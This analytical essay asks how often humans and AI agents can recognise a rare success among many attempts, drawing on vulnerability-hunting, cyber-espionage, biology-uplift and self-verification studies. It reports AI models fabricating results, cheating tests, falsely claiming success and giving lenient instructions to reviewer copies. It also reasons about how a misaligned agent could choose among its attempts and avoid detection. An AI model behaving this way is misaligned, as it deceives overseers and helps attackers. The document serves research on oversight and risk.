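*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025), published that May, gives an unusually clear example of an expert sorting through repeated attempts. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on the same code from a Linux kernel component that shares files over a network. He had already found by hand that, under certain conditions, the code kept using memory it had released, and he wanted to know how often o3 would find the same flaw. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code and no tools, told it which type of flaw to look for, and asked it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm.

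By his count, o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, concluded in 66 that there was no flaw, and raised a false alarm in 28. (These figures add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off.) He only had to check the 36 runs that reported a flaw, of which 8 were right, a precision of 22%.

Heelan then gave o3 a larger sample of about 12,000 lines, enough to cover every command the component handles. The model found the known flaw in one of 100 runs. But while reading the other outputs, he came across a report of a real flaw, similar to the first, that he hadn't known about. He estimates the experiment's signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

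The result depended heavily on his expertise. He had chosen the code, knew what kind of flaw to expect, and had used a related weakness in the same component before. A reader without this background would have faced about 50 false reports for each true one, with little to tell them apart.

Even so, he missed a correct answer in o3's earlier reports, despite being an expert who knew the code well. The report on the new flaw made him realise that his proposed repair for the old one was inadequate. When he went back to the earlier reports, he saw that o3 had recognised the problem with that repair in some of them and had made the same mistake as he had in others. He admits that, with so many false alarms, he can't be sure he would have read every report closely enough to notice.

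These figures describe a model from the spring of 2025 and were probably out of date soon afterwards. On the smaller sample, Claude Sonnet 3.5 found the flaw in none of 100 runs, its successor, Sonnet 3.7, in 3, and o3 in 8. By September 2025, attackers also had agents that wrote their own exploits and tried them on live systems, which removes much of the reading that Heelan did. He had anticipated this in a reply to a comment on his post, where he wrote that it wouldn't matter if a model produced 99% nonsense, as long as something could filter it out. Today's models presumably do better on the same code, but his experiment can't show by how much.

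### How long the reading takes

Suppose one result in 100 is a success and a person needs ten minutes to judge each result. On average, the person must read 100 results to find a success, which takes about 17 hours.

A model can shorten the operator's reading time by screening attempts first. The weak check from the earlier calculations passes 90% of successes and 40% of failures. Because it rejects a tenth of the successes, it takes 111 attempts on average to get one real success past it. About 45 of those attempts pass, and reading them takes 7.5 hours. In general, the reading time per success is the reading time per result divided by the precision of the results the model passes on.

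| Model check before the person reads | Results read per success | Reading time per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 17 hours |
| Passes 90% of successes, 40% of failures | 45 | 7.5 hours |
| Passes 90% of successes, 1% of failures | 2.1 | 21 minutes |

So the weak check saves a patient person more than half their time. At the same ten minutes per report, Heelan's first experiment would have taken 45 minutes of reading per hit. His second, where the ratio was 1 to 50, would have taken about eight and a half hours per hit.

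These are averages, and an unlucky reader could need far longer. To be 95% sure of at least one success, he would need 299 results, which would take 50 hours to read. His time may also cost more than the model does. At $30 an hour, 17 hours of reading would add about $500 to the $100 cost of 100 attempts. A state or a criminal gang could easily afford this, but it might put off someone acting alone.

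The calculation also assumes a reader who never makes a mistake. A reader who accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and acts on the first result he accepts, would stop after about nine results, or an hour and a half, and would be right only one time in 12. If the weak model check went first, and its mistakes were independent of his, he would be right about one time in six. More patience wouldn't help him, because he would stop as soon as he believed he had found a success.

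A human operator's judgement hardly matters when a program can test the results. If each test takes ten seconds, the program can check 100 results in about 17 minutes without the operator's attention.

### Minutes of human review in an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of people supervising agents in a real attack. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

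Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and gave approval before the agents moved from scouting to attacking, before they used stolen credentials to get further into a network, and before any data left it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and developing an exploit, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching a database and sorting what it found, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, also lists the operators' approval of a summary report before the data left the network.

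According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. The operators therefore had to validate all claimed results carefully. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but doesn't say how often the claims were false or how long the validation took.

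False claims about working credentials are easier to catch than false claims about secret documents. A credential that doesn't work fails at the first login, and by Anthropic's account Claude was already testing stolen credentials on one system after another. It also checked its exploits by having the target send back a signal. In both cases the target's response showed which attempts had worked, so the agent could have selected them without a person. Recognising that a supposedly secret document is public, or that it isn't worth stealing, takes knowledge of the subject and of what the operators wanted, so human review probably did add something there.

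A few minutes seems too little time to validate hours of work carefully, though. The operators may have validated most claims by simply trying them out, or they may have done more than Anthropic's examples show.

Many outside experts suspected that the human operators did more than Anthropic claimed. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported doubts about how autonomous the operation was. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, experts say the claim was likely inflated and the human role downplayed. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, independent researchers thought that agents could not yet carry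 out tasks with many steps without human input. They also thought that agents were not much better at automating attacks than hacking tools that had existed for decades. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, wrote that "the threat actors aren't inventing something new here."

If the sceptics are right, the campaign is evidence that attackers in 2025 still needed people to choose among the agents' attempts. If Anthropic's estimate is right, the agents did most of the choosing themselves, helped considerably by targets where they could see at once whether an attempt had worked. Anthropic's report contains no logs that would let an outsider decide between the two. The remark about many-step tasks was a judgement of the agents available at the time, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

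### Novices who cannot judge what they are given

The operators in the GTG-1002 case were professionals. Much of the worry about misuse concerns people with no training, especially in biology, where a model might supply the knowledge they lack.

The largest public experiment on this is a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five laboratory tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with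 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and generally got further through the steps of each task.

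However, selection is only one part of the assistance that the trial measured. The participants had to ask the right questions, decide which answers to trust, and then do the work with their hands, and the results don't separate these. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise wrong or incomplete answers, but they offer this as one of several possible explanations. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the DNA assembly task, where the models often named the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but requested the right ones about as often. This would be expected if they couldn't filter out the bad advice, but also if the models rarely gave them good advice to pick from.

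A test is of limited use to someone who can make only a few attempts, however well it tells success from failure. The participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, and those assembling DNA could send in samples and have the sequence back within 24 hours. But each attempt took slow, unfamiliar handwork, and the trial ended after 39 four-hour sessions, so they could make only a few attempts, whereas the criminal can try 100 programs in an evening.

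*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on biology questions and programming tasks that required no manual work. Some novices could use several models at once, and others had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, but the models often scored higher alone than novices did with them. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical biology, the scores were 61% and 42%.

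The novices tried to choose well, but their judgement was poor. About 83% of those with models tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Yet when they reported being 100% confident, they scored only about 45%, and Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found some of the exam's questions online, which may have contributed to the novices' higher score.

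Researchers can make comparisons like these only if they also test the model by itself. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that every such study test people alone, the model alone, and both together. They propose dividing the combined score by the higher of the other two, so a ratio above 1 means the person and the model do better together than either does alone. The ratio is about 0.5 for the molecular biology questions and about 0.7 for LAB-Bench.

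Bad choices explain only part of this shortfall. Zhang and colleagues' participants wrote their own prompts and sometimes used weaker models, so some may never have seen the answer that the best model would have given. Neither study tested selection directly, by giving novices a fixed set of model outputs, some known to be right, and recording which ones they kept. Such a test would measure people's true and false acceptance rates, as other researchers have done for judge models. The two studies give little reason to assume that an untrained misuser can pick the one good protocol out of 100, though they don't show that novices choose no better than chance.

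### Errors that reviewers tend to miss

Expertise may also offer less protection as models improve. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument about AI agents that do safety research. They worry that human reviewers will approve research containing serious errors even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

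Tasks are "crisp" when experts can verify success and reliably agree on it, and "fuzzy" when there are no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong, and adding similar reviewers wouldn't correct the error. Developers train models partly on human approval, which teaches the models to avoid mistakes that people notice. The remaining mistakes are therefore mostly ones that people don't notice.

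For example, suppose that a model succeeds once in 100 attempts and that 10 of its 99 failures look good enough to fool an expert. If the expert accepts the one success and the 10 convincing failures, about 9% of the attempts he accepts are real successes. After further training, the model succeeds twice in 100 attempts, but half of its 98 failures are now convincing. The success rate has doubled, but only about 4% of the attempts he accepts are real successes. Whether training has this effect in practice, and how strongly, is an open question, because Bowkis and colleagues argue for it but don't measure it.

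They add that agents may make mistakes that no person would make. An agent building a test of whether another model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", and so reveal the test to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that, for now, many of the errors are fairly easy to catch. They cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. An operator who knows that a task is impossible can reject every claim of success, but when success is possible and rare, he has to find the true claim among the false ones.

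The argument is much weaker for an operator who has a test. Bowkis and colleagues note that in most fields, people discover undetected mistakes when they build on a result or use it. Safety research can't count on this, because the discovery might come only after someone has released a dangerous model. A criminal with a copy of the server is much better placed, because he can try each program on the copy. A flawed program will fail to open the server even if it would fool any expert who read it, and he can then try the next one.

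## How well models recognise their own successes

An agent that has no copy of the server must rely on its own judgement. Researchers have measured how well models forecast success before an attempt, judge it afterwards, and repair the errors they find.

To choose among its attempts, an agent has to judge them once they are finished. A forecast made before the agent has written any of its 100 programs applies equally to all of them, so it can't identify the one that works, although it could help the agent decide which of several servers to try. A repair is another attempt, with better odds than a fresh start if the agent has understood what went wrong. But the agent has to notice the error first, and then judge the repaired program as well.

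### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. For example, about 70% of the attempts it rates at 70% should succeed. It *discriminates* well if it rates successes above failures.

Selection depends on discrimination, the model's ability to rate successes above failures. Suppose the model with the 1% success rate gives each of its 100 programs a 1% chance of working. These ratings are perfectly calibrated but don't help the agent choose a program. If the model instead gives the working program a 90% chance and the other 99 an 80% chance, its ratings are very poorly calibrated, but the agent can find the working program by picking the one with the highest rating.

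The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts attempts into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual success across the groups. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses it to test whether agents can tell feasible tasks from blocked ones. For one success and one failure, each picked at random, the same definition is

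AUROC = P(success rated higher) + ½ × P(both rated the same).

A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

Training can improve a model's calibration a lot while only slightly improving its ability to tell its successes from its failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded a small agent for accurate confidence during simulated household tasks. Its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the reward, while its actual success rate was 5.7%. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually failed. Its AUROC early in a task, which measures how well its confidence separated successes from failures, rose by only 0.05 to 0.10.

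A model can also have a respectable AUROC but poor precision when successes are rare. The table below assumes that ratings of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, and that the agent sets its pass mark so that only 1% of failures pass.

| AUROC | Successes that pass | Precision at a 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.58 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.83 | 16% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 34% |

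An even stricter pass mark would raise precision further in all but the first row, at the cost of more attempts.

### Self-correction in 2023 and 2024

Early research on self-correction was discouraging. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and often did worse after trying. Stechly and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on planning tasks fell sharply when models criticised their own plans. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues the same year concluded that asking models for feedback on their own work helped only on certain tasks.

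In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) review this history, which covers models that are now very old, and test whether agents running much newer ones do better.

### Reviewers that could read code but not run it

Kaddour and colleagues randomly picked 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. Other agents running the same model then estimated the chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code, some saw an attempt in progress, and some saw the finished code change, or patch. A fourth group also saw the patch but was told to look for bugs before estimating.

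| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. An operator could correct for that by lowering the estimates, but this would not improve the AUROC after the attempt, which is close to chance. These figures are rough because the sample was small, with as few as 22 successes for one model. The plausible range for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC after the attempt is 0.46 to 0.70.

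Seeing the finished patch didn't improve the estimates. Those made beforehand were slightly better for all three models, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one web browser task, the agent that had seen only the task gave a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting that it had no way to look up. The agent that saw the patch found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

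Agents watching an attempt became less confident as it went on, in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's. Their confidence fell about as much in attempts that later succeeded as in those that failed, so the drop did not predict the outcome.

Looking for bugs made the agents more sceptical and cut the share of failed attempts that they rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%, but each review cost roughly twice as much. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a one-line repair of a library catalogue that turned out to have failed. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave the new field out.

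Whether bug-hunting helps with selection is less clear. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates by 11 percentage points for successes and 12 for failures, so calibration improved but the ranking stayed much the same. Rescaling the original estimates reduced calibration error far more. With Claude and Gemini, bug-hunting lowered the estimates more for failures than for successes, which is what a selector needs, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

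Asking another company's model for a second forecast would have added little. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same forecast, before any attempt, about whether the task would succeed, and only 13% of these shared forecasts were right.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about selection. First, the reviewing agents could read and search the code but not run it, because the researchers didn't want them to see test results. A real agent can usually run its own program. Second, each model made one attempt at each task, so the AUROC measures how well it could tell which of 100 different tasks it had solved. An agent with 100 programs for one server has to tell which attempts at the same task succeeded, and may do better or worse at that.

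*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) tested how well working patches can be told apart from failing ones for the same task. Its method also runs no code, and scores each patch against a set of criteria for the codebase. On 400 tasks that some systems had solved and others hadn't, it reached an average AUROC of 0.83. So reading alone can reveal much more than it did to Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers. However, the 5,834 patches came from a variety of systems, and some of the score may reflect differences between strong and weak systems, which would be absent when an agent compares its own attempts. The AUROC was also lower for working patches that differed from the official solution (0.76) than for those that resembled it (0.87).

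Models judge short answers better than long pieces of work. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), four models stated their confidence in answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85. These figures again come from comparing different questions, so a model could score well partly by stating lower confidence in subjects it is bad at.

### Agents that ran their own checks

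Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied agents that could run any check they liked. Ten agents each attempted the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1 three times by typing commands into a computer. Three language models read the record of each run and marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then restored the computer to its state at that point, ran the official test, and compared the result with that of the agent's own check.

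In one run, an agent had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. It wrote a proof and ran it through a proof-checking program, which rejected one step. The agent worked out that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction, rewrote the step and ran the program again. This time the proof passed, and the official test confirmed it.

| Measure | Average of ten agents | Range |
|---|---|---|
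| Solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90.25% | 87–93% |
| Passing solutions that were correct | 51.52% | 30–67% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 24–76% |

The agents almost always checked their work, although the software they ran in included no instruction to do so. When a check found an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. A pass was much less informative, because nearly four in ten wrong solutions also passed.

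Checking still helped considerably. On average, 32% of the agents' first complete solutions were correct, compared with 57% of their final ones. Most of the improvement depended on repair, which some models did much better than others. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 repaired between 71% and 76% of the errors they detected, while the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, repaired 24%.

Stronger models weren't better at detecting their own errors, though. GPT-5.5 caught 50% of its wrong solutions and Opus 4.8 caught 58%, while Qwen3.5-9B caught 70%. A pass from GPT-5.5 was still more reliable (64% of its passing solutions were correct, against 30% for Qwen3.5-9B), but only because its first solutions were correct four times as often. The ratio t/f, which measures how much a check improves the odds, was about 1.8 for GPT-5.5 and about 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B. The likely reason is that better models make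 subtler mistakes, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found with short programs. If so, the small model had easier errors to find and isn't necessarily the better judge.

The decimal places in these figures overstate their precision. The language models that marked the records agreed with human-corrected labels in 77% to 87% of cases on a test set of only 20 runs. All ten agents also used the same software, and they might check more or less thoroughly with a different set-up.

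### The same check when success is rare

The precision formula shows what a check like this would be worth to an agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts. The average agent passed 90.25% of correct solutions and 38.57% of wrong ones, so

precision = (0.01 × 0.9025) / (0.01 × 0.9025 + 0.99 × 0.3857) ≈ 2.3%.

This is almost the same as the 2.2% for the invented check that passed 90% of successes and 40% of failures.

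The calculation applies error rates from tasks where the first solution was correct 32% of the time to a task where only 1% are correct, and the rates may not carry over. On a task far beyond the agent's ability, most failures might be obvious, such as programs that don't run, and the check would then do better than 2.3%. Or the agent might misunderstand the task, build the same misunderstanding into its tests, and pass nearly everything. The figures also cover only the first round of checks on the first solution, and an agent that kept testing would probably catch more errors.

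A study of unsolved mathematical problems comes closer to the case of rare success. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system checked its own answers in ordinary mathematical language, and 212 passed. Human experts then examined these and reached a clear verdict on 200, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But most of the 63 answered a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, and only 13 of the 200 (6.5%) correctly answered the question he meant to ask.

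We can use these numbers to estimate how much the system's check helped. If it rejected no correct answers, then 13 of the 700 answers were correct, a success rate of about 2%, and the check passed between 27% and 29% of the wrong ones. Passing the check would then have raised the odds that an answer was correct by a factor of about 3.5. If the check rejected some correct answers, the factor was lower. A factor of 3.5 is better than the TerminalBench average but of the same order, and it comes from a setting where correct answers were rare. The data cover one attempt at each of many problems, rather than many attempts at one problem, by a system from January 2026.

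The check cut the experts' reading by more than two-thirds. The system marked about 200 answers as correct, but only 13 were good, and it could not have identified those 13 without the experts. Feng and colleagues classify five of the 13 as apparently new solutions and eight as problems already solved in the literature.

A proof-checking program would remove many flawed proofs but wouldn't catch every failure of this kind. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems in January 2026, and another AI system translated the proofs into a form that a computer could verify. One problem that AI systems solved around that time turned out to have appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection test. The computer could confirm a proof, but not that the result was new or that the formal statement matched what Erdős had meant.

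### Training models to check their work

Kaddour and colleagues relied on instructions alone and name trained verifiers as a natural next step. Training does seem to help, and the best evidence comes from mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, observed that a model asked to write a proof and then assess it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They tried to change this in three steps:

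1. Experts scored a set of proofs as rigorous (1), sound apart from minor errors or omissions (0.5), or fatally flawed (0), and the researchers trained a verifier to predict the scores.
2. The verifier could earn full marks by giving the right score and inventing errors to justify it. So the researchers trained another model to judge whether the reported errors were real, and rewarded the verifier accordingly.
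3. They trained the model that writes proofs to add an assessment of its own work. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the quality of the assessment for 24%.

Under this scheme, a model that has written a bad proof gets a higher reward for admitting the flaw than for hiding it. The reward is highest when the model writes a correct proof and recognises it as correct.

The researchers then had the trained model make 32 separate attempts at each problem on the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs it scored highest were much better than its average proof. This tests selection directly, but the researchers graded the proofs with their own verifier, which they had also used to train the model, so the test would miss any blind spots the model and verifier share.

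The results that human experts graded are more convincing. For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and checked each 64 times. It then rewrote the best ones using the errors it had found, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and it usually identified the real faults in its proofs of the others.

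So repeated checks by one model can work well after the right training, even though repeating an ordinary weak check adds little when it makes the same mistakes each time. It is uncertain how far this extends beyond competitions. Competition problems have known solutions that fit on a few pages, and experts had marked many similar proofs for the verifier to learn from. The Erdős results from two months later came from a different system, but they suggest that checking is much less reliable on problems with no known solution.

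Better models may also keep producing errors that are harder to find, as the TerminalBench results suggest. Shao and colleagues dealt with this by checking each new proof many times and using the confirmed errors to train the verifier further. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely, and its labels agreed well with those of experts. A developer could therefore keep improving a verifier without more expert time for each improvement.

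Training has also helped agents on TerminalBench. Luo and colleagues let each of three smaller Qwen models work until it had a complete solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then took over, checked the solution and repaired any errors. They kept the successful runs, about 7,500 for each model, and trained each Qwen model to imitate only GLM-5.2's part. The three models' single-attempt success rates rose from 27% to 36%, from 46% to 63%, and from 38% to 50%. Training on runs done entirely by GLM-5.2 gave smaller gains. It also cut the smallest model's score on a different set of software problems by 26 points, compared with two points for training only on GLM-5.2's checks and repairs.

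However, these gains have several sources. First solutions were correct about 5.5 percentage points more often, and checking and repair together added about another seven. It is unclear how much of this came from better detection. In the original tests, GLM-5.2 caught 54% of its own wrong solutions, a smaller share than any of the three smaller models, but it had the best repair rate of all ten. The smaller models may therefore have learned more about repairing errors than about finding them, and repair is of little use when an agent doesn't recognise that its attempt is wrong.

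Models may be able to get still better at recognising their successes, because they seem to have information about them that their outputs don't reveal. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared ways of predicting whether an agent's run had succeeded, in nine combinations of model and task environment. Methods that read the model's internal activity gave the best predictions in all nine. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words gave the weakest. A developer who can read this activity could use it to check an agent's work, but an agent would need training, or access to its own internals, before it could use the same information to choose among its attempts.

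### Failing to notice and failing to report

An agent that falsely claims success may have missed its failure, or it may have detected the failure and not reported it. The difference matters because an agent that can identify which of its attempts worked can act on the right one, even if its false reports would mislead a human operator.

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described several cases in which a model seems to have known that its work was incomplete or flawed. When Claude Opus 4.5 had wrongly reported finishing a large task, it typically admitted the error as soon as he asked whether it had followed the instructions in full. An agent setting up new computers saw a script fail but told him the job was done. Another agent built a set of test questions that gave away part of the answer. It showed him a tidy sample without comment when he asked to see some of the data,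 but pointed out the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

Greenblatt finds it unclear how aware the models were of these problems before he asked, and asking can itself prompt a model to look again. Kaddour and colleagues asked their reviewers directly for the chance that a patch was correct, and the reviewers still couldn't tell good patches from bad. These findings are compatible, because an agent can easily see that it has skipped half of a job, while a subtle bug in a finished patch is much harder to spot. It is unclear whether Claude knew that its claims about credentials in the GTG-1002 campaign were false or failed to notice.

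Greenblatt suspects that training is responsible, because it may reward work that merely looks successful if the results are hard to check. He attributes the behaviour mostly to habits that training rewarded, combined with something like motivated reasoning. He doesn't think the models are deliberately deceiving anyone or pursuing a hidden goal.

If he is right, overclaiming could also weaken an agent's own judgement. The models he used were reluctant to test a whole program from start to finish, and preferred narrow tests they were confident of passing. He guesses that this is because failed tests tended to go with low rewards in training. An agent with this habit would miss some of its errors even while pursuing its own goal, because it would never run the tests that exposed them.

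Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helps, but Greenblatt found that these reviewers were easy to fool. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them lenient instructions. Some agents' write-ups convinced reviewers of results that didn't exist, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poor measures of real progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheated achieved less but looked better.

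Greenblatt had several agents work in parallel on improving a numerical score, then asked a model to describe and merge their approaches. One approach owed its high score to blatant cheating. The merging model didn't clearly report this and went ahead with the merge, and he wasted time on the result. When he asked the model about cheating, it immediately confirmed it. A misaligned agent that relied on another copy of itself to select among its attempts could make the same mistake, unless it also asked the copy about cheating.

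Greenblatt's observations are mostly of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and he notes that his tasks are unusually difficult and long-running, which makes such problems more common. In April 2026, he estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear, on tasks as hard for the models of that time as his were for the models he used. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree about the result and no program can check it.

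## When the task itself reveals success

An agent that judges its own work poorly can still find a rare success if the outcome is obvious. If the agent in the company network can keep trying its 100 programs on the server, it will get in when it runs the one that works. This is the main objection to the argument that repetition helps a misuser much more than a misaligned agent. The argument's third premise, that models recognise their own successes poorly, is based on tasks where models had to read their own work or write their own tests. On a task with a *machine-checkable outcome*, a program or the environment can confirm the result quickly and without expert judgement, so the premise can be true without preventing the agent from finding its success.

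The objection is clearly right about some tasks. How far it reaches depends on what feedback dangerous tasks give, and to whom.

### Four properties of feedback

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five properties that make a task easy to check: everyone agrees which solutions are good, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and the result ranks solutions rather than just passing or failing them. Wei wants to predict which tasks AI systems will learn. An agent choosing among its own attempts needs much the same properties, but the feedback must also concern the agent's actual goal.

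The speed of the check limits how many attempts the agent can test. At a 1% success rate, an agent whose check takes ten seconds can test 360 attempts in an hour, with a 97% chance of at least one success. If the check takes a day, the agent can test only 30 in a month, with a 26% chance. Wei's extreme example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test on the general population. An agent with enough equipment can make up for slow checks by running many at once.

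The agent pays to check every attempt, including the failures, so the price of a check matters. If an attempt costs a, a perfect check costs c, and attempts succeed with probability p, each success costs (a + c)/p on average. For the model with the 1% success rate and $1 attempts, each success costs $101 with a one-cent check and $5,100 with a $50 check. Some checks also risk exposing the agent, since a test on a live system can alert the system's owner.

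A selector's accuracy depends on its true and false acceptance rates, t and f. When a successful attempt opens a server, f is practically zero, whereas the agents' own tests on TerminalBench passed nearly four in ten wrong solutions.

Finally, a signal can be fast, easy to obtain and accurate but measure only a step towards the goal. If a share g of genuine steps leads to the goal, the precision for the goal is the precision for the step multiplied by g. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) gives an example from phishing. Researchers have studied how convincing a model's fraudulent emails are. But Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers write obviously suspicious emails on purpose, so that only the most susceptible people reply. If he is right, an agent that sent its most convincing email would be choosing badly, even if it measured convincingness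 perfectly.

### Six tasks compared

The agent in this table has a computer and an internet connection, but no laboratory and nobody to help it.

| Task | What a person could observe | What an agent could observe | When | What the signal measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access to a test system | Whether the system lets them in | The same | Seconds | The goal, if the real system is like the test system |
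| Finding an unknown software flaw | A crash or a forbidden action, and whether it matters | The same crash or action, if it can run the software | Seconds to hours | A step |
| Proving a theorem in a formal language | Whether a proof-checking program accepts the proof | The same | Seconds to minutes | The goal, if the formal statement is the intended one |
| Persuading someone | Replies, tone of voice, later behaviour | Replies, and behaviour that leaves a digital trace | Minutes to months | Usually a step |
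| Laboratory biology | Results at the bench and from instruments | Only what a person or machine reports to it | Hours to weeks | Usually a step |
| Remaining undetected | No visible response so far | The same, plus any logs it can read | Never for certain | Only failure |

In the first three rows, an agent with the right software sees almost everything that a person sees. The differences begin with persuasion, where most of the feedback is what the target says. The target may agree politely and then do nothing, and a person who knows them may sense this sooner than an agent that sees only text. But if the goal is a payment, the agent can check whether the money has arrived just as well as a person can.

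In laboratory biology, the agent depends on others for evidence. Even people at the bench wait a long time for results, which is one reason participants in the novice biology trial could make so few attempts.

Staying hidden gives the worst feedback, because the only sign of success is that nothing happens. Suppose defenders miss half of all intrusions and respond visibly within a day to 40% of those they notice. After a quiet day, the chance that nobody has noticed rises only from 50% to 63%. In the earlier formula, t is 1 and f is 0.6, so a quiet day multiplies the odds that the intrusion went unnoticed by about 1.7, less than the invented weak check did. Waiting longer helps if defenders eventually act, but they may prefer to watch quietly.

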